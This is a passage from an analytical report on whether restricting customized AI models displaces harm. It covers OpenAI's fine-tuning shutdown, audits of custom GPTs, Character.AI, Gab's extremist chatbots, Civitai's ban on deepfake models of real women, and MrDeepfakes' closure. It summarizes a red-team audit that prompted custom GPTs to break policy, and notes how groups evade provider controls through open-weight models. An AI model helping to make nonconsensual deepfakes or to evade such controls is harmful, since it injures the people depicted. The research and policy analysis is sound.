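That increase doesn't mean harmful use rose eightfold. Anthropic may have had more users or caught more of the people who broke its rules, and one person may have opened thousands of accounts. The total also includes people who broke its rules on which countries it serves. The published totals don't separate customized chatbots from ordinary accounts, so they can't show whether local norms made abuse more or less common.

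OpenAI's figures are even less useful for this purpose. *Trust & transparency* gives counts of government requests for data and of child-safety reports, which numbered 126,597 in the first half of 2026. It gives no total for banned accounts or for fine-tuned models that failed the safety test. OpenAI also publishes figures for the European Union, but its suspension figures overstate the number of closed accounts. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company counts warnings to users as suspensions of service, and it counts each action separately when it takes several against the same content.

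Individual cases give more detail about how people misuse a model, but not about how often. In February 2026, OpenAI described accounts it had banned for romance scams, influence operations, and links to Chinese law enforcement. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that several of these users had combined ChatGPT with other tools, including social media accounts. Banning them from ChatGPT would not have closed their social media accounts.

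### OpenAI's fine-tuning service, 2023 to 2027

OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. By April 2024, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. The company expected most organizations to eventually have models customized for their industry or business. Its examples were ordinary commercial uses, such as the job site Indeed fine-tuning GPT-3.5 to explain why a job might suit someone. This let Indeed shorten its prompts by 80% and go from under a million messages a month to about 20 million.

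Fine-tuning was cheap enough for a hobby forum. When OpenAI extended the service to GPT-4o in August 2024, it charged $25 per million training tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If a forum supplied 100 examples of 500 tokens each and the training went through them three times, the cost would be

100 × 500 × 3 = 150,000 tokens, or $3.75

Using the finished model cost extra, but price would not have stopped many groups.

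OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service in stages. It stopped accepting new customers on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 it closed the service to customers that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. New training jobs end for everyone else on January 6, 2027. A group that trains a version of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 just before that date will be able to use it for about a week before both models shut down.

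OpenAI told developers in an email that it was ending self-serve fine-tuning because newer models follow instructions much better, prompts are now cheaper and faster, and fewer uses require fine-tuning (quoted in Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). One customer guessed in a forum post, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, that the company wanted to save money. OpenAI may have had other reasons, but nothing in the email suggests that harmful customization was one of them.

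The closure will still remove some harmful models along with the useful ones. Most groups will also have to customize OpenAI's hosted models through instructions instead of fine-tuning. The misalignment that sometimes follows narrow fine-tuning comes from changing a model's weights, which instructions don't do. However, a group that wants a model to behave badly can still instruct it to, and a group that needs fine-tuning can look for another provider.

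### Where a customer can go instead

A customer who leaves OpenAI can't take a fine-tuned model with them, because OpenAI never gives customers the weights. But the customer usually still has the training examples and can use them to train another provider's model. That model will behave somewhat differently, and the new provider's checks will apply instead of OpenAI's.

Moving to Microsoft was easiest, because it sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service. In February 2026, before OpenAI announced the closure, a Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila (2026) promised existing customers, in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, that they could keep training those two models until at least the end of September. Their fine-tuned versions will run until March 31, 2027, eleven weeks longer than at OpenAI. New customers had to sign up by the end of March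 2026, so a group that OpenAI turned away in May was too late for these models. The announcement set no such deadline for GPT-4.1. Sawers also mentions Google's Gemini, through its Vertex AI service, and Anthropic's Claude, through Amazon Bedrock, as options for businesses.

Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, works differently because it trains open-weight models. The company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) says the service started in 2025 with 14 models and has since added more than 20, the largest with a trillion parameters. The models include OpenAI's open-weight family, GPT-OSS, so a group can still fine-tune an OpenAI model after OpenAI's service closes.

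Tinker also gives customers more control over training. An OpenAI customer uploads a file of examples and chooses a method, while a Tinker customer writes the training program, including the formula that scores the model's answers. The program calls four functions on Tinker's machines to produce text, calculate how each weight should change, make the changes, and save the result. Thinking Machines Lab manages the hardware, so it can still refuse a customer. But a harmful purpose would be harder to recognize if the customer's program generated new examples as it ran, because the company would have no complete file to screen beforehand. If the company banned a forum that already had a copy of its adapter, the forum could still use the adapter elsewhere because the base models are public.

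### Approval for companies that pass on access

A group may also get an OpenAI model through another company's service. Some of these services let users choose among models from many developers and give each one whatever instructions they like. OpenAI then deals with the service and may not know which group wrote the instructions.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) added a rule for such companies, effective November 20, 2026. Any "model-access intermediary", or other service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, needs OpenAI's review and approval in advance. An application doesn't need approval just because it uses an OpenAI model to power its features, so the comedy forum's insult bot would probably be exempt. A site that sold its visitors open access to GPT-6 would not. A site where visitors write their own characters for an OpenAI model to play is harder to classify,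 because the characters are a feature of the site but the visitors have something close to direct access to the model.

The rule brings back prior approval for this one group of customers. In 2022 OpenAI stopped making developers wait for its approval, then stopped requiring them to register their applications, and relied on monitoring instead. Prior approval lets OpenAI ask an intermediary, before any abuse occurs, how it will identify and block abusive users. The requirement may also push some groups toward open-weight models if the intermediaries they use are refused or don't apply.

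Two months before announcing the approval rule, OpenAI had started to cut off one company that passed on its models. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated August 28, 2026, proposed to stop supplying Cursor, a coding tool, on November 12. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX, the new owner, would keep to its terms. It has not given this dispute as a reason for the approval rule. The dispute does illustrate how penalizing an intermediary can also affect developers who have broken no rules, since everyone who used OpenAI's models through Cursor stood to lose them there.

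The same policies forbid customers from using OpenAI's models, or text those models produce, to train a substitute. OpenAI argues that such training can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards. But OpenAI would have difficulty enforcing the ban against people who copy another forum's public conversations and train a model on their own computers.

### Chatbots customized by instructions

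OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, so the best evidence on customized OpenAI models comes from GPTs. These are versions of ChatGPT that users make by writing instructions and, optionally, adding files or connections to other services, and users can publish them in OpenAI's GPT Store. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) makes a GPT's builders responsible for what it produces and lets the company remove any GPT for any reason without notice.

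OpenAI can also limit a GPT's audience without deleting it. According to its report for 2024 under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI can keep a GPT off the Store's front page, remove it from the Store, or stop everyone but its maker from using it. Removal from the Store works much like a Reddit quarantine. An automated system checks each GPT when its maker first shares it and again when the maker submits it to the Store.

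In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested how well custom GPTs followed OpenAI's rules. They searched the GPT Store with words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework" and successfully tested 782 GPTs in three areas: romance, cybersecurity and academic work. GPT-4o wrote five requests for each GPT, based on the GPT's description, that were meant to get it to break OpenAI's policy for that area. GPT-4o then judged whether the answers broke the policy. Its judgments matched a researcher's hand labels on 39 of 40 answers.

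The researchers found that 459 of the GPTs, or 58.7%, broke a rule at least once. The rate was 98.0% for romance, about two thirds for academic work, and 7.4% for cybersecurity. The overall figure says little about the Store as a whole, because the researchers had chosen subjects close to OpenAI's prohibitions. A single bad answer was also enough to fail. If a GPT had a 10% chance of breaking the rule on each of five independent requests, its chance of failing would be

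1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

so a GPT could fail the audit while behaving properly most of the time.

Rodriguez and colleagues sent the same requests to ordinary GPT-4 to find out whether customization was the cause. They could repeat the test for 688 of the GPTs.

| | Ordinary GPT-4 broke the rule | Ordinary GPT-4 complied |
|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT broke the rule | 348 | 34 |
| Custom GPT complied | 14 | 292 |

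The original model also failed in 348 of the 382 cases (91%) where a customized one did. Results for GPT-4o were almost identical. The researchers conclude that most violations came from the underlying model and that users' instructions usually contributed little. This conclusion makes sense for academic work. One popular GPT wrote an entire university essay on request, as ChatGPT would have, although its maker had advertised it only for searching and summarizing documents.

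The conclusion is less convincing for romance, because OpenAI's rule prohibited GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship". A GPT that its maker advertises as a girlfriend plainly fits that description, but ordinary ChatGPT doesn't, even if it agrees to play a girlfriend and uses the same words. The comparison treats the two answers as the same violation, which understates what the makers contributed. They gave the behavior a name and a listing in a public store, and some added links to outside services that offered similar chatbots.

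Those listings also bring in people from outside the group. Most of the audited GPTs had fewer than 1,000 recorded chats, but a few had more than 100,000. The people who wrote the instructions for the popular ones were setting norms for many strangers, who may have seen only the name and a short description.

OpenAI was slow to act on the results. Five days after the researchers emailed it the evidence, the company expressed interest but asked them to report each GPT through a public form, which they considered unworkable for so many. Two weeks later, seven of the reported GPTs were gone, including one that offered sexual guidance to teenagers and others that helped with cheating or hacking. If the researchers reported all 459, 1.5% had been removed. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) had already found several "girlfriend" chatbots despite the ban on them, and warned that makers could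 avoid banned keywords by using synonyms.

Better screening of conversations would not fully protect users whose GPTs connect to other services. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) collected 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 of these connections, which OpenAI calls Actions. Several Actions collected passwords or other sensitive details that OpenAI forbids them to collect, and only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed what they gathered. Although the model stays on OpenAI's machines, the user's password is sent elsewhere, and OpenAI can't retrieve it by removing the GPT.

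### Character.AI and Gab

Character.AI is built around customization by users, who write a character's personality and can let anyone talk to it. The company came under pressure after parents sued it, including a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with one of its characters. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25 and limit their chats to two hours a day until then. Teenagers could still use characters to make stories and videos.

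Because this backstop depends on the user's age rather than a character's behavior, the company doesn't have to judge millions of characters one by one, and it protects minors from harmful characters that nobody has reported. It also takes away harmless characters that some teenagers enjoyed. Its effect on total harm depends on how many teenagers lie about their age or move to a companion app with weaker protections, so a drop in teenagers' use of Character.AI would not show whether total harm fell.

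The social network Gab runs its own chatbot service. In February 2024 *Wired* reported that Gab had launched almost 100 chatbots, including versions of Adolf Hitler and Donald Trump, and that several questioned or denied the Holocaust. Gab's managers had chosen this behavior, so reporting a chatbot to them would have been pointless. Only an outside supplier, such as a company that rented Gab a model or processed its payments, could have imposed a limit. A network can avoid limits from a model provider by running an open-weight model on its own servers.

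Isolation is also less effective against a chatbot than against a server of users. Mastodon administrators could block posts from Gab's server, but anyone with a web browser could copy a Gab chatbot's answers and paste them into an account on another site. These chatbots show that a group can make a tool for extremist propaganda, and Holocaust denial hurts people outside the group wherever it spreads. Researchers would have to trace the copied text to find out how far it spread from Gab.

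### How to tell whether the closure moved harm elsewhere

To show that OpenAI's closure displaced harm, researchers would first need to measure how much harm its customers' fine-tuned models were causing. If nearly all of those models wrote job recommendations or formatted data, there would be little harm to displace. Researchers would then need to follow the same organizations, whether they switched to instructions on OpenAI's newer models, fine-tuning at another provider, or open-weight models on their own hardware, and count the harmful answers and the people affected in each case. Counting new models on Tinker would not be enough, because those models could all be harmless.

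The study would also need a comparison group. The closure has an advantage over Reddit's bans here, because OpenAI did not select organizations for their bad behavior. The July 2 cutoff is less useful for this comparison than it first appears. An organization that had last used its model 59 days earlier kept its access, while one that had last used it 61 days earlier lost it, and the two should otherwise be much alike. But OpenAI notified its customers just four days after the 60-day window began on May 3, so anyone who learned of the rule in time could stay eligible by sending a single request. Those who lost access in July therefore mostly had no use for their models or had not read the notice.

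The May 7 cutoff gave new customers no such opportunity. OpenAI could compare organizations that ran their first job in the last days of April with organizations that had uploaded a training file by then but not yet started a job. The second group was presumably about to fine-tune a model when the cutoff prevented it. This comparison would still depend on the two groups being similar, and the slower organizations may have been less committed. The January closure will be harder to study because OpenAI retires GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 eight days later, which forces existing customers to change models anyway. Any change in their behavior could come from the new model or from the loss of fine-tuning.

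A complete study can't exist yet because the last customers can start jobs until January. It is unclear whether anyone has studied the two earlier cutoffs, and OpenAI's notices list dates but not where customers went. Outside researchers could do little of this work alone, because they would need OpenAI's records of who trained what and its competitors' records of which customers came to them.

European law might eventually give researchers access to some of these records. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) reports that the European Commission placed ChatGPT and Reddit under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act in August 2026, and that they must comply by January 2027. Those rules let approved researchers request data on risks to the public. But the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and OpenAI sold fine-tuning to developers as a separate service, so these requests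 might not cover the fine-tuning records. They would certainly not cover a model that a group runs on its own computers.

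## User-made image models after a host banned them

Unlike OpenAI, a model host gives customized models away as files. Civitai, which opened in November 2022, hosts models that generate images. Most of its files are adapters that teach an open-weight model a new style, object or face. Its users shared models of real people, mostly women, with no sign that those people had agreed, until Civitai banned such models in May 2025. This is the closest parallel in AI to Reddit's bans, but Reddit's users had to rebuild their communities elsewhere, while Civitai's users could copy the files.

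### What Civitai's users made

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models that users had tagged "celebrity" by the end of 2024, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Users did not apply the tag only to famous people, since at least one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of about 2,100 models of real people that the researchers examined more closely on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women.

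Nobody knows how many of these models people used for sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" and well under 1% "nude", but they had reason to be discreet because Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people on its pages. The site still allowed models that could produce such pictures, as long as their sample pictures were clean. This rule kept visitors from seeing the pictures on the site but did not protect the women whose images people made at home.

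The site's culture also rewarded this work. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) describes a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models. Wagner and Cetinic examined more than 40 million images and found that the share rated above the mildest level rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. The second-mildest level includes revealing clothing, so not all of these images were explicit. The study did not follow individual users, so the rise could reflect new users as well as changing habits.

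Some of the site's norms came from elsewhere, through captioning software. Training an adapter requires captioned pictures, and most people let a program write the captions. Wagner and Cetinic could identify the type of program for about 11,000 popular models. More than 70% of these used an anime image board's vocabulary, which has many sexual terms and few for subjects such as nature. People who had never visited that board were using its labels to train models, including many of real people.

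The norms could also reach users who hadn't asked for them. Wagner and Cetinic prompted the site's ten most downloaded complete models with only the word "woman" or "man". The women in the resulting images were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. This contrast is less surprising because some of the ten models were designed for explicit images. But people who download a popular model for another purpose may still get images of women that reflect its makers' norms.

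Another test was more reassuring about how far a customization spreads. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) tested 170 models that their makers had advertised for purposes that model hosts restrict. On requests for the kind of image each model was made for, the average harmfulness score was 3.42 out of 5, compared with 3.07 for the unmodified base models. Across all harmful requests, the customized models averaged 3.12. The increase in harmfulness was therefore mostly limited to the kind of image each model was made for, unlike the misalignment that sometimes spreads through language models after narrow training. However, an AI model assigned the scores, and the base models already produced harmful images fairly readily.

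Civitai also let users pay one another for custom work. When it introduced these "bounties" in 2023, the technology news site 404 Media found at least one for a private person (*Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People*). Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. Of these, 323 were for the likeness of a real person, and 289 of those targeted women. Only 24 were openly sexual, but a buyer who received a model could use it for anything. Bounties typically paid about $5 or $6.

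Other members sometimes objected. Leibo and colleagues expect this kind of disapproval to keep a community's norms in place. But when members questioned the ethics of one request, the poster replied that the woman in the pictures was his wife. Nobody on the site could check his claim, and the woman had no way to confirm or deny it.

### Payment processors and the May 2025 ban

Civitai's firmest early limit was a ban on photorealistic depictions of minors. It also adopted safety principles from Thorn, a child-protection organization. The company reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child sexual abuse imagery and removing five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed for photorealistic images of minors, and they take this as evidence that a host can enforce a rule when it tries. But Wang and colleagues later put 1,105 models from eight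 hosts in a category for minors in sexual contexts, though that category is not limited to realistic images.

Civitai enforced its rules about adults less firmly. In August 2024 it prohibited bounties for real people, but Ghosh and colleagues report that such bounties were still on the site when they wrote their paper. The site also had a standard reminder that only clean, noncommercial images of real people were allowed. It appeared on 86% of the bounties for real people that were not openly sexual, but on only 14 of the 24 openly sexual ones (58%).

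Pressure from payment companies had more effect. In April 2025, it led Civitai to ban depictions of incest, self-harm, several fetishes, hypnosis and guns pointed at people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai still allowed models of real people, but it made them harder to find and stopped their makers from earning money from them.

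Despite these concessions, Civitai's card processor stopped handling its payments on May 23, 2025, because it was uncomfortable with AI-generated explicit content, according to LA Weekly. That month Civitai banned all models and images of real people. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, the company called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". It also cited new rules in the United States and Europe.

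The law had been moving in the same direction. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which passed that month, made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes without consent. Britain already prohibited sharing them and planned to prohibit making them. In February 2025, the British government had announced plans to criminalize possessing, creating or distributing AI tools designed to produce child sexual abuse imagery. But neither country had explicitly banned distributing tools for making sexual deepfakes of adults, as the AI news publication Transformer pointed out that July in *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. The payment companies had therefore obtained a restriction that legislators had not imposed.

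Civitai was much easier to pressure than Kiwi Farms, whose activity had not visibly suffered when payment companies dropped it. Civitai had investors, about three million registered users, and a virtual currency it sold for real money. Pressure from payment companies works best against a host that wants to remain a normal business and does little against people who give files away.

404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* describes an alternative host that also "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models under pressure from payment companies. Makers who sell their work directly may be harder to restrict. Wang and colleagues traced 668 models, mostly pornographic or based on fictional characters, to what appears to be one commission business with 914 completed orders. But many makers send customers to subscription and tipping sites, which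 also need card payments, so payment companies could put pressure on those sites too.

The April rules removed legal material along with abusive material, and the companies that demanded the changes did not have to explain them to Civitai's users or hear an appeal. This was far from the divided authority that Leibo and colleagues propose, because a few private firms could impose a limit that Civitai could not easily refuse.

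### The copies on Hugging Face

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their models before it deleted them. Volunteers who had begun organizing earlier in May copied models in bulk, much as r/The_Donald's moderators had used the subreddit's quarantine to prepare a new site. Advance notice of a deletion is fair to people who want to keep legitimate work, but it also gives everyone else time to make copies.

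In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people and that more than 5,000 were available on Hugging Face. The larger number is consistent with the earlier count. Users were uploading almost 2,400 of these models a month in December 2024, and five more months at that rate would give

34,439 + 5 × 2,400 = 46,439

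At least one in ten banned models was available again within about two months. The true share could be much higher, because the reporter counted only the copies he found.

Researchers and journalists disagree about whether Hugging Face's rules allowed these models. Hawkins and colleagues quote a ban on content published without the explicit consent of the people represented, which would cover nearly all of the models. 404 Media found no rule explicitly prohibiting models of real people. Either way, a model made for sexual images of someone who had not consented broke the rules. Hugging Face had also been inconsistent before. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, the company removed models that imitated the Chinese president singing but left similar models of Joe Biden.

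Hugging Face did not reply to 404 Media's questions about the 5,000 models. When Transformer asked about them a week later, a spokesperson said the company was always working to identify prohibited content and invited the journalists to report any they knew of. Transformer sent a list of links, and by July 24 the company had removed only some of the models and had not closed the accounts of the most prolific uploaders.

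OpenAI had given much the same answer to the researchers who audited its GPT Store. Waiting for individual reports works poorly against bulk copying. The copies' names did not reveal whom they depicted, so ordinary visitors were unlikely to recognize and report them. But a few accounts had uploaded many of the models Transformer reviewed, so closing those accounts could have removed a large number at once.

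At least one model that journalists found on Hugging Face had not moved there because of the ban. It was made for sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager, and by late July it had been on the site for almost five months, so someone must have uploaded it before Civitai announced even its April rules. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) write in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that some models remained available for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. In Transformer's article, that figure is only how long this one model had been online.

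### Three percentages from one archive

Two studies from 2026 measured what survived in an archive that collects models from Civitai and other hosts. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied the archive through a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users request and share sexual deepfakes. Wang and colleagues searched the archive directly, along with seven model hosts. The two studies' percentages are easy to confuse because they are shares of different totals.

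| Share | Of which models | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | Explicit models in the archive that users of one 4chan board linked to | Deleted from the original host at least once |
| 12% | All harmful models that a keyword search found in the archive | Removed from Civitai |
| 79% | The archive's harmful models dated April 2025 | Dated April 24 |

Cui and colleagues gathered links over 41 days in early 2026. Of the 4,216 models that were still accessible, 1,451 were described by their makers as explicit, and almost all of these were in the archive. A host had deleted about 900 of the explicit models (63%) at least once. The researchers conclude that hosts should concentrate on preventing publication, because deleting models afterward achieves so little.

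The 900 models prove that deletion often fails, but the percentage cannot show how often. People have more reason to link to an archive when the original is gone, and the researchers could only count models that were still accessible. Suppose hosts had deleted 10,000 such models and 900 survived. If users of the board linked to those 900 and to 530 that no host had deleted, the share would be

900 / (900 + 530) ≈ 63%

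even though 91% of the deleted models had disappeared. If all 10,000 had survived and users linked to the same 1,430, the share would still be 63%.

The 12% comes from a much broader collection. Wang and colleagues call a model harmful if any of seven hosts restricts its advertised purpose, so many of their models were acceptable on the sites where people first posted them. Three quarters involved sex or nudity, and more than a third imitated copyrighted characters. Of the archive's 8,318 harmful models, 997 had been on Civitai and were no longer there. Most of the other 88% had never been banned, so that figure doesn't measure successful deletion.

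Wang and colleagues' search could not count every deepfake model after the ban. They found only 935 models of real people across all eight sites, compared with more than 34,000 on Civitai alone in 2024. Such models may have become harder to find, but the two studies also used different search methods. Hawkins and colleagues could use Civitai's "celebrity" tag, while Wang and colleagues searched for about ten keywords in each category and would have missed copies with meaningless names.

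Civitai announced its content rules on April 23, 2025, and 79% of the archive's harmful models from that month are dated the next day. This figure supports an even weaker conclusion than it first appears to. Wang and colleagues describe the pattern as a sudden migration from Civitai and suggest that the new rules influenced where developers put their models.

The paper does not give the number of models, but its other figures imply a minimum of about 580, or around 7% of the archive's harmful models. Users created 451 harmful models on Civitai in April, and the archive held 61.87% of the harmful models dated that month on the eight sites. If the other six sites had added none, the archive would have had about 732, and 79% of those is about 580. The real number is higher if the other sites added any.

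That date could reflect one operator importing a batch of models rather than developers deciding to leave, because every harmful model the researchers found in the archive was a copy from another site. Developers do not seem to have left Civitai, where the number of new harmful models fell only from 451 in April to 446 in May. 404 Media also dates the organized copying to May. The April rules could still have prompted the import, since an archivist might have expected deletions to follow. Researchers could test this by checking whether the archive's harmless models have the same date. If they do, someone probably copied everything available, regardless of what the new rules prohibited.

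### Two months later on 4chan

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of displacement in 282,154 posts from a different 4chan board, counting those that mentioned models, adapters, guides or other resources for making sexual deepfakes. These mentions rose briefly in July and August 2025, about two months after Civitai's ban, and the paper suggests that sharing may have moved to 4chan.

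The data begin on June 9, after the ban took effect. Mentions could have been just as common in April, in which case the summer rise would be a return to normal. The ban also came in the same month as the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the closure of MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, either of which could have sent people to 4chan.

A rise in mentions might even mean that models had become scarce. About 8,000 of the 34,000 posts that mentioned a resource were requests, and people have more reason to ask for something when they can't easily find it. One user wrote in July that people had been making new celebrity models privately since Civitai's ban, and that he could not find models of two women. His complaint suggests that people kept making models but that the ban made them harder to find.

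The ban may also have encouraged people to learn to make their own models. Among the few users who posted under a name, Medeiros and colleagues identified 71 who started posting their own deepfakes after taking part in other ways. Of these, 40 had previously interacted with someone who shared instructions. The researchers see these teachers as an important target for enforcement. But they do not report how many users interacted with a teacher and never made anything. The teachers may have talked mostly to the most active members, who were likely to start anyway.

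The same study has better evidence about a different kind of restriction, because it covers the months before and after the restriction began. In October 2025 a commercial service for making sexual deepfakes changed its terms so that it could cancel the credits it gave users for recruiting others. Mentions of the service on six subreddits fell sharply, and many of the remaining ones were complaints about lost credits. Removing the reward evidently reduced the advertising. The study could not measure whether customers made fewer images, and some users moved to other services.

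### Whether people made fewer images

No study shows whether fewer people made sexual deepfakes after Civitai's ban. Hawkins and colleagues point out that model hosts cannot supply this information, because people use the models on their own machines. Download counts are a poor substitute, since someone may download 50 models and never open them, or make thousands of images with a single file.

Cui and colleagues come closest to measuring use, because they counted images and videos. They found 24,105 sexual deepfakes on their 4chan board in 41 days, or almost 590 a day. This is ample evidence that production continued into 2026. But they have no count from the same board before May 2025, so they cannot tell whether production had fallen.

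They do report a change in the victims. People whom their classifier did not recognize as celebrities accounted for 55.8% of the material, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Part of the difference arises because the earlier research included a marketplace that allowed only celebrities. The high share still matters for judging the ban, which could have greatly reduced images of celebrities without helping other people at all. A model of a particular person is most useful when many pictures of that person are available, as they are for an actress, but newer tools can work from a single photograph. Someone who wants to humiliate a classmate therefore doesn't need the kind of model that Civitai deleted.

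Better tools also make overall trends hard to interpret. Kamachee and colleagues cite the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, which reported finding about 265 times as many realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 as in 2024. Video models improved greatly in that period, and Civitai had prohibited realistic sexual material involving children long before the May ban on models of real people. The increase is alarming, but it can't show that the ban failed.

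Kamachee and colleagues argue that obstacles reduce harm even when determined people can get around them. Their main example is a developer that removed adult material from the training data for one version of its open-weight image model. Searches on Civitai for three explicit terms returned 128 images made with that version, compared with at least 179,000 for the version before it and 300,000 for a later one. The filtered version was clearly much less useful for making explicit images, but people could keep using the older version, so the total number of explicit images may not have fallen.

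The argument is more convincing for a large host that casual users visit. Civitai had at least 12 million visitors a month in late 2024, and many of them would never look for an archive. If every deleted model survived elsewhere but only one in five former users went to find it, use would fall by 80% even though availability was unchanged. Use could also fall less than availability. The 100 most downloaded celebrity models made up 0.3% of the total but accounted for almost 10% of downloads, so if volunteers saved the most popular models first, a small collection could meet a much larger share of the demand.

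Users don't need to download a model or own a powerful computer if another company runs it for them. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the harmful models they studied on two services that do this. More than a third of these matched entries in the archive. But the services also have the control over how models are used that Civitai gave up when it distributed files. Neither service publishes how often customers use each model.

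Some banned models reappeared on Hugging Face and others apparently did not. Researchers could count new deepfakes of each celebrity before and after May 2025, then compare the women whose models volunteers restored with the women whose models disappeared. A larger fall in the second group would suggest that deleting a model reduces its use. The new law and the closure of MrDeepfakes should have affected both groups, which would help separate their effects from the ban's. But volunteers probably restored models of the most popular women first, so researchers would have to compare women who were targeted about equally often before the ban.

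## A deepfake site closes: a quasi-experiment on displacement

MrDeepfakes, a large deepfake site, closed in the same month as Civitai's ban. It had replaced a community that Reddit banned in 2018. Researchers have studied what followed each closure.

### From r/deepfakes to MrDeepfakes

People on r/deepfakes swapped celebrities' faces into pornographic videos and taught one another how to do it. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that the subreddit had more than 90,000 subscribers. Reddit banned the subreddit in February 2018, about two months after it became active, and the site MrDeepfakes opened eight days later.

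In *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (2023), Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues compared activity on the MrDeepfakes forum with activity on r/deepfakes. From January 2020 to August 2021, the forum averaged about 725 posts a month, or 9.5% of the subreddit's peak in January 2018. By this measure, the community lost most of its activity. But the peak came when journalists were writing about r/deepfakes, and interest might have fallen even without a ban. The figure also leaves out MrDeepfakes' video pages, the site's main attraction.

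Requests for paid deepfakes grew even though discussion shrank. Members of r/deepfakes had posted about seven a month, while MrDeepfakes members started 70 such threads in August 2021 alone. Timmerman and colleagues found that members expected other platforms to ban them and saw MrDeepfakes as the only dependable place to learn. A popular free deepfake program directed its users to the forum for technical help, so someone who wanted to learn face-swapping for film effects could end up on a site where 98.5% of the requests were for pornography. The researchers warn that blanket bans can strengthen the uses they are meant to suppress.

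*Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that MrDeepFakes attracted little engagement in its first few years and grew quickly only after 2021, when interest in sexual deepfakes rose generally. By November 2023 the site hosted 42,986 videos with more than 1.5 billion views. The Reddit ban probably explains why the community had its own site, but it is a poor explanation for growth that began three years later. If Reddit had left r/deepfakes open, the same rise in interest might have reached Reddit's much larger audience.

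MrDeepfakes had its own local norms but barely enforced them. It allowed deepfakes only of celebrities, who could qualify by having 100,000 Instagram followers. Han and colleagues looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often and found that 271 (14%) fell far short of the site's thresholds, including 29 with no online presence. The site also prohibited scenes of rape, abuse and humiliation, but a search for related terms returned 1,017 videos. Unlike a subreddit, MrDeepfakes had no administrators above it to enforce its norms.

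### A law, a closure and three other sites

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a US federal crime to publish real or AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent. It also requires platforms to remove such images on request. The House passed it on April 28, 2025, and President Trump, who had already said he would sign it, did so on May 19. MrDeepfakes announced its closure on May 5, saying that a critical service provider had permanently cut it off. The provider may have been reacting to the law, but nobody has confirmed this.

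Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the vote and the closure as a single event and measured what happened at 4chan and two other sites. They call these two Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. The data cover 48 weeks from November 2024 to September 2025, including 23 weeks after the vote.

Each site has sections for deepfakes and for other kinds of pornography. The researchers used synthetic control, predicting activity in a deepfake section from a weighted average of the other sections on the same site. Website A has a section for deepfakes of adults who meet a fame requirement. On Website B, where users tag their own posts, they tracked the tags "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities". On 4chan, they tracked Adult Requests, a board where people ask others to find or make sexual images.

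To judge whether chance could explain a gap, they repeated the analysis as if each comparison section had been the affected one. For every section they calculated

ratio = average squared gap after the event / average squared gap before it

A high ratio means the prediction was accurate before the event and much less accurate afterward. If the deepfake section has the highest ratio among 27 sections, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037.

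| Section | What they counted | Weekly difference from prediction | Rank of ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, Adult Requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | New contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | New contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
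| Website B, Fakes | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, Celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |

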